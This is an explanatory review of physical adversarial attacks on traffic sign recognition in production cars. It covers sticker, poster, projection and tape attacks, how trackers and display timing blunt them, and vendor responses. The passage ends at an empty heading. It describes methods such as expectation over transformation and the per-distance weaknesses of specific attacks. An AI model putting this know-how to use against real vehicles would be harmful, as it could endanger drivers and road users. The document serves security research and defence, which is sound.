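# Hiding and appearing attacks on traffic sign recognition in production cars: why results on the whole vehicle differ from results on the model

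## How a car reads traffic signs, and what the two attacks try to do

Traffic sign recognition (TSR) is a driver-assistance function that reads road signs from a camera image and shows them to the driver or, in some cars, acts on them. The camera usually sits behind the windshield near the rearview mirror, and the sign appears in the instrument cluster, on the central screen or in a head-up display (Menon, 2026, *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*). Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least 13 offer camera-based TSR.

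The software that finds the sign is a neural network, and a specially designed pattern can change its output while a person sees at most an odd sticker. Security researchers have been printing such patterns and testing them on traffic signs since 2017. Most of them attempt either a hiding attack, which makes the system miss a real sign, or an appearing attack, which makes it report a sign that is not there. Both often succeed against detection networks running on a researcher's computer. Results on whole cars differ, mostly because of the processing that happens between the camera and the dashboard.

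### From camera frame to dashboard

Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph approaches a stop sign and, further down the road, a 25 mph speed limit sign. Its camera captures still images, or frames, commonly at 20 or 30 a second. At 200 m, a sign is about 10 by 10 pixels in the image, according to *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* by Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), who develop such systems at the chipmaker Qualcomm. The sign's width in the image doubles each time the distance halves, so the camera gets its useful views when the car is close. At 30 mph the car covers the last 50 m in under four seconds, which gives about 110 frames at 30 frames a second.

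Each frame goes to the detector. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security), describe its output as a set of detections, each with a box around the object, a class such as "stop sign", and a confidence score. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, find and label objects in a single pass and are fast. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first pick out candidate regions and then label them, which takes longer but tends to be more accurate.

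The software discards results with low confidence scores. *DARTS* (2018), an early study of attacks on sign recognition, used the simplest form of this rule, in which the software outputs the label with the highest confidence only if that confidence exceeds a threshold. A hiding attack can therefore succeed if a pattern on the stop sign lowers the score below the threshold, even if the pattern doesn't make the sign resemble anything else.

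Detectors also make mistakes without any attacker. Motion blur can make them miss a sign in one frame, and a round red advertisement can produce a false detection in the next. Object tracking, the next stage, reduces the effect of these errors by linking detections of the same object across frames. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual design. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and speed from noisy measurements, predicts where the box should be in the next frame. The tracker matches new detections to these predictions, mostly by how far the boxes overlap, and corrects its estimate. It opens a track only after the detector has found the object in several consecutive frames, and deletes the track only after a much longer run of misses. Following earlier research, the paper uses 0.2 seconds to open a track and 2 seconds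 to delete one, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second.

Once the stop sign is being tracked, an attack must fool the detector in 60 consecutive frames to remove it. Jia and colleagues conclude that even a 98% success rate per frame is too low for that. If frames were independent, an attack with that rate would succeed 60 times in a row with a probability of about 30%. This figure is only a rough guide, because a pattern that fails at one distance tends to fail in the neighboring frames too. A sticker that works from the moment the sign comes into view has an easier task, since it only has to prevent six consecutive detections. Production systems are closed, so their tracker settings may well differ from these.

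Lazar and colleagues measured how much tracking helps in ordinary use, on a set of deliberately difficult drives. Their detector alone found 73% of the signs, and 66% of its reports were correct. Adding the full tracker raised these figures to 74% and 71%. The tracker recovered a few signs the detector had missed in single frames and removed a larger number of brief false ones. Their system then applies a relevance filter, which drops signs that face the other way, belong to a side road or are more than 100 m away. A false sign would also have to pass this filter. The system combines the camera with lidar, a laser range sensor, whereas TSR normally relies on the camera.

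Tracking covers gaps in detection of at most about three seconds. Some production cars also use spatial memorization, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's position, however long that takes.

Wang and colleagues drove four production models and noticed that the dashboard display did not follow the detector's output from frame to frame. In one car, the stop sign symbol came on before the car reached the sign and stayed on until the car had passed it. In all three models that read speed limits, the limit appeared only when the car was halfway past the sign. A driver needs to know about a stop sign in advance, but a new speed limit applies from the sign onward, and showing a higher limit early would encourage speeding. Because of this timing, someone testing an attack cannot tell from the dashboard what the detector did in any particular frame.

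In many cars the process ends with that symbol. In others, the reading also goes to planning software, which chooses a path and a speed, and then to control software, which issues the commands for steering, braking and acceleration. Wang and colleagues name Tesla as a maker whose cars try to react to signs automatically. Khan and colleagues point out that each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so an error in perception can affect the car's braking. A person can usually intervene, because up to Level 2 on the industry's 0-to-5 scale of automation, the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Map data and legal requirements also affect what a car does with a reading.

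### Hiding, appearing and misclassification

In a hiding attack, an attacker might put a printed sticker on a stop sign. People still see a stop sign, though it looks slightly vandalized. The detector returns no box for the sign, or a box with too low a score, so the dashboard doesn't display it.

An appearing attack (some papers call it an "appearance" or "creating" attack) might be a graphic on the rear doors of a van. The driver behind sees odd artwork while the dashboard shows a limit of 5 km/h. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists billboards, the backs of vehicles and clothing as possible carriers, and stresses that the attacker never has to touch a real sign. It also requires that people not mistake the object for a real sign, since otherwise it is merely a fake sign. This is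 a matter of degree. When 121 people were shown pictures and asked whether each contained a real sign, 90% said yes to the genuine signs and 21% to the attack patterns.

Such patterns are possible because people and detectors rely on different features. Ma and colleagues generated stop sign attacks, leaving out one feature at a time. Without the lettering, the detector still reported a stop sign in 82% of the images, while people recognized one in only 19%. Without the shape, the rates were 62% for the detector and 35% for people. It seems that people depend heavily on the word, while the detector can recognize the sign from its shape and color.

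The third type is misclassification, in which the system reads one sign as another, for example a 35 mph limit as 85. Khan and colleagues separate targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses the false reading, from untargeted ones, where any false reading will do. Both replace a true reading with a false one. To make the dashboard show 85 instead of 35, the pattern has to suppress the correct reading, as a hiding attack does, and also produce a stable false one. If the detector reads 35 in some frames and 85 in others, the result depends on how the manufacturer's software resolves the conflict. An untargeted attack may achieve little more than hiding, because a car that reads a speed limit sign as a parking sign gets no speed limit from it.

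### What the attacker knows

Studies of these attacks differ widely in how much they assume the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one that assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. The attacker can then calculate how each change to a pattern would affect the confidence score, and use this to improve the pattern step by step. NIST calls full knowledge a very strong assumption, but says these attacks are studied to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attack assumes little or no knowledge of the system. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the trained values.

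A black-box attacker can try submitting inputs, watching the outputs and adjusting the inputs in response. This is difficult with a production car because it shows only a symbol or no symbol, without a confidence score, and each trial requires driving past the sign. The attacker can instead use transfer, which means building the pattern on a surrogate, a model the attacker does have, and then trying the finished pattern on the car's closed system. This can work because networks trained on similar images often come to depend on similar features.

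Wang and colleagues chose transfer for their tests on production cars because commercial TSR software is closed and nobody has a generally effective way to reverse-engineer it. The earlier studies that reported effects on commercial cars used the same setup. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a paper on stickers along the edges of signs, also regards black-box attacks as closer to real conditions, but it notes that carrying a white-box pattern over to other models is commonly called "gray-box". Researchers working on traffic signs more often call this a black-box transfer attack.

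An attack can become much less effective on a detector it wasn't designed for. Ma and colleagues pasted an earlier group's appearing pattern into 1,000 background scenes and ran eight detectors on them. The pattern worked in 98.6% of cases on its surrogate detector, but in fewer than 5% on most of the others. A high white-box score is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on a car whose detector the attacker has never seen.

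### Model level and system level

Even a pattern that transfers well has only fooled the detector. At the model level, researchers check the detection network's output on each frame and report a per-frame success rate, the share of frames in which the attack works (f_HA for hiding, f_AA for appearing). At the system level, they check what the whole vehicle does over one approach to a sign. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) built *SoK*, their survey of 53 papers on attacks and defenses in autonomous driving, around this distinction. They argue that an error in one component may never affect the vehicle's behavior, because the missed object is still too far away for automatic braking to matter or because tracking fills in the missed detections. They also found that the field generally lacked system-level evaluation.

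System-level results include display outcomes, which are whether the driver is shown the right sign when it matters, and driving outcomes, which are whether the vehicle stops, brakes or changes speed. Wang and colleagues count an attack as failed if the correct sign is on display when the driver needs to react to it. Neither outcome can be inferred from the other. For example, in a car that only displays signs, an attentive driver who sees the stop sign through the windshield will stop whatever the dashboard shows. Ma and colleagues report both kinds of outcome, but they observed the displays in two production models on the road, while the unnecessary stops happened in a simulator.

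An attack can also score well on the model without changing how the car drives. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carried the printed patterns. In several tests, the model detected a stop sign instead of the pedestrians much of the time, but the vehicle did not stop. The paper leaves the explanation to future work.

The same f_HA can lead to different results on the dashboard. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign for four seconds, or 120 frames, and a sticker hides the sign in half of them, so f_HA is 50%. If the detector finds the sign in the first 60 frames and misses it in the last 60, a tracker with the settings given above opens a track after six frames and keeps it through the two seconds of misses, until the car reaches the sign. The driver sees the right symbol, so the attack has failed. If the misses instead alternate with the detections, a tracker that needs six detections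 in a row never opens a track, and the dashboard stays blank.

Wang and colleagues use a similar case to compare the two attacks in a car that keeps each detected sign in memory until it has passed the sign. Each attack always works in one half of the approach and never in the other, so both have a 50% success rate at the model level. At the system level, the hiding attack succeeds 0% of the time and the appearing attack 100%.

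## Tests on detection models, scored frame by frame

Most published success rates for hiding and appearing attacks come from tests without a car. Researchers print a pattern, film it from various distances and angles, run the video through a detection network and count the frames where the attack worked. This work produced the methods that others later tried on production cars, and most of the evidence on why a pattern works at one distance and fails at another.

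### One pattern for many viewpoints

A white-box attacker improves a pattern step by step by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the attack is from succeeding. In a hiding attack, the loss can be the detector's confidence that the picture contains a stop sign, which the attacker's software lowers until it falls below the detection threshold. In an appearing attack, the software raises the detector's confidence in a sign that isn't there.

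A pattern made this way from a single photograph is fragile. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this fragility would protect cars, because a camera on a moving car sees a sign from many distances and angles. They printed altered stop signs on office paper and photographed them. When they altered the signs with one of their three methods, a YOLO detector found 29% of them from 0.5 m away, compared with 65% of the unaltered signs. From 1.5 m, it found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the pattern made almost no difference. They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove toward it with a webcam on the windshield. In one case, the detector mistook the sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognized it in all the others. They expected such attacks to work only within a narrow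 range of distances, and thought a simple majority vote over recent frames would correct the errors.

OpenAI published a reply within five days, according to Quartz. In that reply, *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) agreed that ordinary patterns fail under small changes. Enlarging an altered photograph of a cat by 0.2% restored the correct label. But when Athalye optimized the picture over many random rescalings, rotations and shifts at once, it still fooled the network under all of them.

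Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named this method expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker looks for the altered image x′ that maximizes

E[ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn at random from T.

Here x is the original image, T is the range of transformations the attacker expects, such as changes in distance, angle, light and camera noise, and t is one random draw from that range. P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen label y after the transformation. d measures how different the altered image x′ looks from the original, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts. E is the average over all draws. Software can't compute this average exactly, so at each step it adjusts the image to do better on a small random sample of transformations. A hiding attack replaces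 the first term with the negative of the detector's confidence in the real sign.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle with a pattern of this kind and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The network labeled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in 2. Making a pattern work across a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change to the object. Because the objective is an average, a pattern can score well while failing at some distances if it does well enough at the others.

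### From classifiers to detectors

The turtle fooled a classifier, which labels a picture that mostly shows one object, whereas a detector has to find the object first. Another group had by then used a method called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) to make printed stop signs that a classifier misread from many positions. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran that group's images and videos through the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

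Their explanation was that the RP2 group had cropped each frame to the sign and resized the crop before classifying it, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to locate the sign itself, and its box is never exact, so the pattern's position within the box varies slightly from frame to frame. The detector may also use the sign's surroundings, which the crop leaves out.

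Two months later, three of the four had built signs that did fool a detector. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) created three patterns by minimizing the detector's average stop sign score over frames from 12 videos. When they pasted the patterns into videos digitally, Faster R-CNN missed nearly all the signs. They then printed the patterns, stuck them on a real stop sign and drove past it. The detector found the sign in 65% of frames with the first pattern and 43% with the second, compared with 58% and 48% for an ordinary stop sign nearby. Only the third pattern, which was far more extreme, clearly reduced detection, to 37% of frames compared with 74% for the ordinary sign.

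The ordinary sign is an important control. The detector missed it in 26% to 52% of frames, so a hiding rate can include many misses that would have happened without any attack. (It was also smaller than the altered signs, 20 inches against 30, so the patterns' real effect was probably somewhat larger than these figures suggest.)

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, extended RP2 from classifiers to detectors. Their target, YOLO v2, divides the image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each. A hiding pattern has to keep the stop sign probability low in all 1,805 boxes, so they minimized the highest of these probabilities. Their first patterns stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the image. They solved this by placing and rotating the sign at random during optimization.

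They then filmed the printed results, starting 30 feet away and continuing until the sign left the camera's view. A poster covering the whole sign hid it in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. Two rectangular stickers hid it in 85.0% and 63.5%, and did especially badly at the end of the videos, when part of the sign was out of view. Running the same videos through Faster R-CNN, for which they hadn't designed the patterns, gave 85.9% indoors and 40.2% outdoors for the poster, and 58.9% and 18.9% for the stickers. Wang and colleagues quote the last figure as RP2's transfer rate. It is the lowest of the four, but it comes from the test most like a sticker on a real road.

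*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) adapted EOT to Faster R-CNN and produced stop signs that the model consistently detected as other objects. Changes in viewpoint are therefore not a reliable defense, although the Illinois group was right that the early RP2 signs, designed to fool a classifier, didn't fool detectors. The group's argument about majority voting was harder to answer. Eykholt and colleagues replied that their patterns hid the sign in most frames, so a majority vote would still miss it, but they left open how the attack would affect a complete control system.

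Tests on classifiers alone have continued. *The Outline of Deception*, from late 2025, reports success rates of up to 90% for patches that follow the edge of a sign and blend in with it. The researchers also photographed printed versions from several distances and angles. But they attacked only classifiers, which don't have to find the sign, so the 2017 objection still applies.

The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) describes a different limitation of many detector tests. They use general-purpose detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and the only traffic sign these detectors can recognize is the stop sign. Their results are weak evidence about speed limit signs, which more cars in later tests could recognize than could recognize stop signs.

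### Longer distances and transfer to other detectors

Thirty feet is about 9 m, but a car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 m to brake on a dry road. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) cites that braking distance as a reason to aim for longer ranges. Its method, which later papers call SIB, changes the loss for hiding attacks so that it lowers the final confidence and also pushes the signals in the network's inner layers away from those a normal stop sign produces. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues also optimized the pattern against realistic backgrounds collected from the internet, since detectors learn what usually surrounds a sign.

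For appearing attacks, Zhao and colleagues made one pattern for long distances and another for short ones, and nested one inside the other. They did this because a camera far away picks up only the coarse shapes in a pattern, while one close by also records the fine detail.

They tested at distances from 1 to 25 m and angles of up to 60° to either side, and the best success rate was 92.4%. Outdoors, the rates were over 60% on YOLO v3 and over 78% on Faster R-CNN. The outdoor rate was at most 72% on three other detectors that were not used to design the attack. Wang and colleagues report a 46.1% transfer rate for the hiding attack. When Ma and colleagues retested the nested pattern for appearing attacks, it hardly worked on models other than its own surrogate.

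*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which introduced the FTE method, added the effects of the car's camera to the simulated conditions. Its transformations include blur and loss of resolution, which affect video from a moving car. The method covers hiding, appearing and two kinds of misclassification, and the researchers tested it on YOLO v5 in sun, under cloud and at night. They also reported success on one production car. Wang and colleagues list FTE's hiding rate as 98.8% and its transfer rate as 89.8%.

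Reported transfer rates rose from 18.9% to 46.1% to 89.8% within four years, but each group had chosen its own detectors and conditions. None of the groups had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three hiding attacks. They filmed printed versions outdoors from 0 to 30 m, then ran all three attacks on the same six detectors.

| Method | Reported rate on its own surrogate | Reported transfer rate | Average transfer rate on the same six detectors |
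|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 18.9% | 42.6% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 46.1% | 38.9% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 89.8% | 35.7% |

The large differences disappeared under equal conditions, and the oldest method did slightly better than the others. The rebuilt attacks aren't exact copies. On its own surrogate, the rebuilt SIB attack did much better than the original (84.5% against 60.5%), while the other two came within three percentage points of their originals. Even so, much of the apparent progress in transfer probably reflects differences in how the groups tested.

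### Patterns from image generators

All the methods so far adjust a pattern pixel by pixel, and the results often look like colored noise. In 2018, *DARTS* moved toward more ordinary-looking objects by altering company logos and made-up signs until a sign classifier labeled them as traffic signs. It reported success rates above 90% in drive-by tests.

In 2024, Sato, Yue and colleagues introduced NDD, an appearing attack that uses a text-to-image model. As Ma and colleagues describe it, the attacker requests an altered stop sign in a text prompt and doesn't optimize the picture against a detector. Ma and colleagues retested the idea with their own prompts in 1,000 digitally composed scenes. On average, eight detectors classified the pictures as stop signs in 15.3% of cases without the word "STOP" and 45.8% with it. The version with the word hardly qualifies as an appearing attack, because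 68% of the people who saw it thought it was a real stop sign.

Ma and colleagues' own method, DiffSign (November 2025), combines an image generator with optimization. The prompt describes a sign with something else, such as a painted ghost, in place of its lettering. A detector scores each picture, and the software adjusts the generator's inputs to raise the score. A second loss keeps the picture close to the text describing the replacement. When Ma and colleagues removed the detector's score, the success rate for stop signs fell to 0.9%. Removing the second loss left the rate high, at 88.6%, but the word "STOP" often reappeared in the picture.

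The patterns were printed as 60 cm posters and filmed outdoors from 0 to 30 m at several angles. The average success rate was 83.3%. The speed limit pattern worked in 97.7% of frames in sun, 98.8% under cloud and 96.6% at night. The stop sign pattern was more sensitive to light, working in 85.4% of frames in sun, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. At night, it did worst at the longer distances.

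DiffSign transferred better than the earlier methods. In sunshine and seen head-on, its stop sign pattern had an average success rate of 64% to 100% on each of six detectors other than its surrogate. It did worst on YOLO v4, which detected a stop sign in every frame within 10 m but in only 44% of frames at 15 to 20 m and 17% at 25 to 30 m. Results also varied with test conditions. The detector DETR detected a stop sign in 99% of the outdoor frames but only 42% of the digital scenes, in which Ma and colleagues had resized and rotated the pattern at random.

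The user study's results on how inconspicuous the patterns are were more mixed. People mistook DiffSign's images for real signs in 21% of cases, the same rate as for SIB's. When participants judged whether the images were likely to appear in daily life, 41% said yes for DiffSign, compared with 12% for SIB and 14% for FTE. Most participants therefore still found the DiffSign images out of place. The study also used still pictures, so it doesn't measure what a driver would notice in passing.

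Ma and colleagues then tested defenses. At high strength, simple image processing such as compression, blurring or added noise stopped some of the attacks but not all. Three other defenses, NAPGuard, SAC and NutNet, look for suspicious patches in the image and remove them. DiffSign still succeeded in 83% of cases against NAPGuard, 58% against SAC and 44% against NutNet. With NutNet in place, however, the detector found only 4% of genuine signs. NAPGuard preserved 97% of genuine detections but gave little protection.

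The likely reason is that these defenses look for unnatural image content, and DiffSign's pictures resemble ordinary graphics. ContraNet, which checks whether the meaning of an image matches the network's prediction, caught the patterns without text but missed those with some lettering. Ma and colleagues suggest training detectors to rely more on the words on a sign. An attacker would then have to include readable text, and people would recognize the object as a sign.

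### What the average leaves out

Almost all the rates above are per-frame success rates, f_HA or f_AA. The simplest way to get one is to count over all frames at once. Many papers instead divide the approach into distance bands, calculate a rate for each band and then average the bands:

f_HA = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / n

The two procedures agree only if every band contains the same number of frames. Suppose a camera records 90 frames close to the sign, where the attack works 80% of the time, and 30 frames farther away, where it works 20% of the time. Averaging over all the frames gives 65%, while averaging the rates for the two bands gives 50%.

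The choice of distances also affects the result. Wang and colleagues' rebuilt FTE attack reached 98.7% on its own surrogate at the distances used in the original paper, but their stop sign test over the full 30 m averaged 47.5%. The added distances probably explain at least part of that gap.

Either way, the average no longer contains the order of the frames or the place where the attack worked. Wang and colleagues published the rates for each band, with every attack running on the detector it was built for:

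| Distance to the stop sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Average (f_HA) | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |

RP2 and FTE have similar averages but fail at different distances. RP2 hides the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 m and mostly fails between 15 and 5 m. A car at 30 mph covers those 10 m in about three quarters of a second, or 22 frames at 30 frames a second. The detector would find the sign in roughly 18 of those frames, which is probably enough to start a track if the tracker needs six detections in a row. FTE already fails between 20 and 15 m, where the detector finds the sign in 97% of frames.

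Both cars would probably detect the stop sign before passing it. With RP2, however, detection might come only in the last 15 m or so, too late to help a driver who relies on the display and hasn't started braking.

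## Demonstrations on one or two production cars

Since 2019, several groups have tested their patterns on the road, usually with one or two cars. They had no access to the cars' software and could observe only its final output. In most trials, this was a symbol on a display or a message on the car's internal network. In two trials, the car's driving also changed.

### Altered speed signs on a test track

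The automotive security unit of Harman, a supplier of car electronics, ran the earliest of these trials. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tested misclassification attacks, such as a pattern on a 50 km/h sign meant to make the car report 100. They chose speed limit signs because most commercial systems at the time couldn't read other signs.

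They built the patterns on their own sign classifiers, extending the method of *DARTS*, and used only shades of gray so that the changes resembled wear or sun damage. They knew nothing about the car's software and at first expected fewer than 5% of the patterns to transfer to it. Finding the few that worked could have meant printing hundreds of full-size signs, so they screened the patterns indoors. They showed about 1,500 altered signs on a television, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 m away at various angles, and ran the photographs through a second classifier that they had not used to design the patterns. They also photographed the unaltered signs from the same positions and counted only the positions where the classifier read the unaltered sign correctly. About 100 altered signs fooled the second classifier from more than 90% of these positions. They then chose by hand which ones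 to print, partly by how visible the changes were.

The road trial took place at a test range in the Negev desert near Beer-Sheva, Israel. The team set up altered and unaltered signs around the track and drove an unnamed production car past them for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h. Over several hours of driving, the light and the car's position in the lane varied. The team recorded the TSR output from the CAN bus, the network over which a car's components exchange messages. This record is more reliable than notes taken by someone watching the dashboard.

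When the car passed an altered sign, it reported the true limit, the false limit the researchers had chosen, or no limit, or its TSR froze for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues counted the false limit and the freeze as successes. By that count, about 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

The 40% depends on those definitions. A car that reports nothing while passing a speed limit sign has done what a hiding attack is meant to make it do, but Morgulis and colleagues counted this as a failure of the attack, because ignoring a manipulated sign is a valid way to deal with it. They counted the freeze, which they hadn't expected and couldn't explain, as a success because it disrupted the system, although the car never displayed a wrong limit.

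The 40% is also a share of only the designs that passed the indoor screening. The team didn't print the others, so nobody knows how many of the 1,500 would have worked, or whether the screening helped. The consistency from lap to lap is stronger evidence than the percentage, because a sign that fools the car lap after lap, at different speeds and in different light, is unlikely to do so by chance. The car may instead have read signs poorly on that track. Its reactions to the unaltered signs could have ruled this out, but the paper reports only its reactions to the altered ones. The paper doesn't name the car's maker or include a reply from it.

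### Projected signs and a Mobileye camera

In the same year, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev asked whether fooling a commercial system required such elaborate patterns. In *MobilBye*, they projected pictures of speed limit signs instead. Their car was a Renault Captur with a 630 PRO, an add-on unit from the camera supplier Mobileye. The unit has a windshield camera and a small display, and it warns the driver but doesn't control the car. The researchers drove toward a projection screen at about 25 km/h and checked whether the unit displayed the projected limit.

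The unit accepted signs in the wrong colors, including one in black and white. It rejected all seven wrong shapes the team tried, including a triangle and a star, but rejected only some of the wrong numbers. It ignored projected limits of 27, 43 and 200, but displayed 88 as 80, 71 as 70, and both 180 and 190 as 110. The team made 20 drives in every hour of the day. The projections worked at all hours but worked best in the evening and at night, when a projected image stands out more.

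The timing result is the most relevant to the gap between model and vehicle. A projection lasting 100 ms was enough, but shorter ones failed, which the researchers attributed to the camera's frame rate. If the Mobileye camera runs at 30 frames a second, 100 ms is three frames, half the number a tracker with Jia and colleagues' settings needs to start a track.

For a final demonstration, the team mounted the projector on a drone and projected a sign onto a building near the passing car (Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, a later version of the paper). The unit displayed 90 km/h on a city road with a limit of 30. The researchers did not say how many attempts this one success took. They had sent their findings to Mobileye and Tesla and were still waiting for replies when they published.

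These projections don't fully meet the definition of an appearing attack, because a person who notices one sees a speed limit sign. The group addressed this in their next study, *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020), by showing the sign very briefly. They tested a Mobileye 630 and a Tesla Model X with two generations of Tesla's own hardware. They call a flat image a "phantom" if an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) treats it as a real object.

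In the first round, held at night, the researchers projected human figures onto a road and road signs onto trees and other surfaces, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*. The Tesla braked for a projected pedestrian, and the Mobileye unit reported the projected signs. The researchers then inserted a road sign into a digital billboard advertisement for a fraction of a second. The Mobileye unit reported this sign too, and the Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road for a stop sign. No other trial in this group has made a production car stop for a sign that wasn't there.

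Accounts differ on how long the stop sign was visible. Nassi and colleagues give 125 ms on their project website. According to a press report reposted on the technology news site Slashdot, the sign had to be visible for 0.42 seconds to fool the Tesla reliably and for an eighth of a second (125 ms) to fool the Mobileye unit. Nassi and colleagues may have given the Mobileye figure for the Tesla. Even 0.42 seconds, about 13 frames at 30 frames a second, is a small part of a normal approach to a sign. The billboard in these tests was a television-sized screen beside a small road.

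Neither company accepted that the tests had exposed a fault. The researchers told the security news site Threatpost that Mobileye had seen "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw" in the results. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* reports Mobileye's view that the unit had detected an image of a street sign and should accept it. Tesla wouldn't comment on the findings because some of the tests had used an experimental stop-sign recognition function. According to Slashdot, it later replied that Autopilot is only for attentive drivers who keep their hands on the wheel and are ready to take over.

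Tesla's first answer does limit the result, since an unfinished function made the car stop. Mobileye's answer is reasonable for a unit that only displays signs, but it assumes that a camera can't be expected to tell a sign from a picture of one. The researchers disputed this and trained four small networks to judge a detected object's light, surface, depth and surroundings. In their tests, the combined networks separated phantoms from real objects almost perfectly.

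### Tape on a 35 mph sign

The best-known trial used only a strip of black tape. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work by the research team at McAfee, a computer security company. The team began with a webcam and their own classifier, and designed stickers that made it read a 35 mph sign as 45. The classifier was otherwise hard to fool, and still read 35 when they put stickers in random places or covered part of the sign.

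The team then tested the stickers against a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, which both used a Mobileye camera with an EyeQ3 chip. The stickers worked almost immediately, and the display showed 85. The researchers kept reducing the number of stickers to see when the effect would stop. They ended with one short strip of tape on the 3, and the car still displayed 85.

A smaller change was enough to fool the closed production system than the model on which the researchers had developed the stickers, although transfer usually weakens an attack. One likely reason is that the tape makes the 3 look more like an 8, an effect that doesn't depend on the quirks of a particular network. McAfee reports the number of runs in a separate test matrix, and its main account describes the results only as highly reproducible.

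A misread limit affects the car's speed only if another function uses it. In these Teslas, Speed Assist determined the speed limit, and the adaptive cruise control could adopt it as its target speed. McAfee's team found that this seemed to work only with the first version of the cruise control, and only when the driver double-tapped the lever to switch it on. *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* (Stumpf, 2020) describes McAfee's video. The car rolls slowly and reads the sign, and 85 appears on the instrument cluster. The driver then switches on the cruise control, and the car accelerates until the test ends at 50 mph.

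McAfee says the driver braked for safety well before the car reached 85 mph. Even so, MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph, which is the difference between the true limit and the false one. The tape did make the car begin to accelerate toward a false limit, but only after the driver had switched on the cruise control in a particular way. The cruise control also adjusts to the vehicle ahead, so, as Stumpf points out, the tape couldn't make the car drive into stopped traffic.

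McAfee's researchers also tested a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, and the tape didn't appear to fool it. They call this testing "very limited", and the evidence that newer cars resist the tape comes from this one vehicle. It was presumably not a Tesla, because Tesla had stopped using Mobileye cameras in 2016 and its newest models didn't seem to read traffic signs at all. Nobody knew how many older cars were vulnerable either. Stumpf estimated that about 50,000 Teslas had the affected hardware and that up to 5.7 million vehicles contained the same chip, including models from Audi, Mazda and Nissan. But nobody seemed to have tried the tape on those makes, whose software may treat the camera's reading differently.

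McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about its findings in the fall of 2019. Both expressed interest but had no plans to change the existing systems. Mobileye said newer versions of its camera already dealt with the problem. According to MIT Technology Review, Tesla acknowledged the findings and said it wouldn't fix that generation of hardware.

Mobileye objected more strongly once the results were public. A spokesperson told the magazine that the altered sign would also fool a person into reading 85, and that the company didn't regard tricking the camera this way as an attack. *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020) quotes Mobileye as adding that it designed the camera to assist a human driver. The company said self-driving cars would also check the camera's readings against other data, such as crowdsourced maps.

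The objection depends on which number people read. If most drivers also read 85, the tape has produced a misleading sign, and the car makes the same mistake as a person. If they read 35, the tape is a misclassification attack. McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign didn't realize that anyone had altered it, but someone who took the 3 for an 8 wouldn't have noticed either. The team would have had to ask people which number they read, much as Ma and colleagues later asked people whether their pictures contained a real sign.

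A driver who read 85 on a 35 mph road would probably doubt it, and software that compared the reading with a map would probably flag it. The car in McAfee's test evidently had no check strong enough to reject the number. Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's research group, told Beene that attackers were unlikely to use the trick before cars drove themselves, and that he hoped manufacturers would have fixed such flaws by then.

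### A hidden sign and generated pictures

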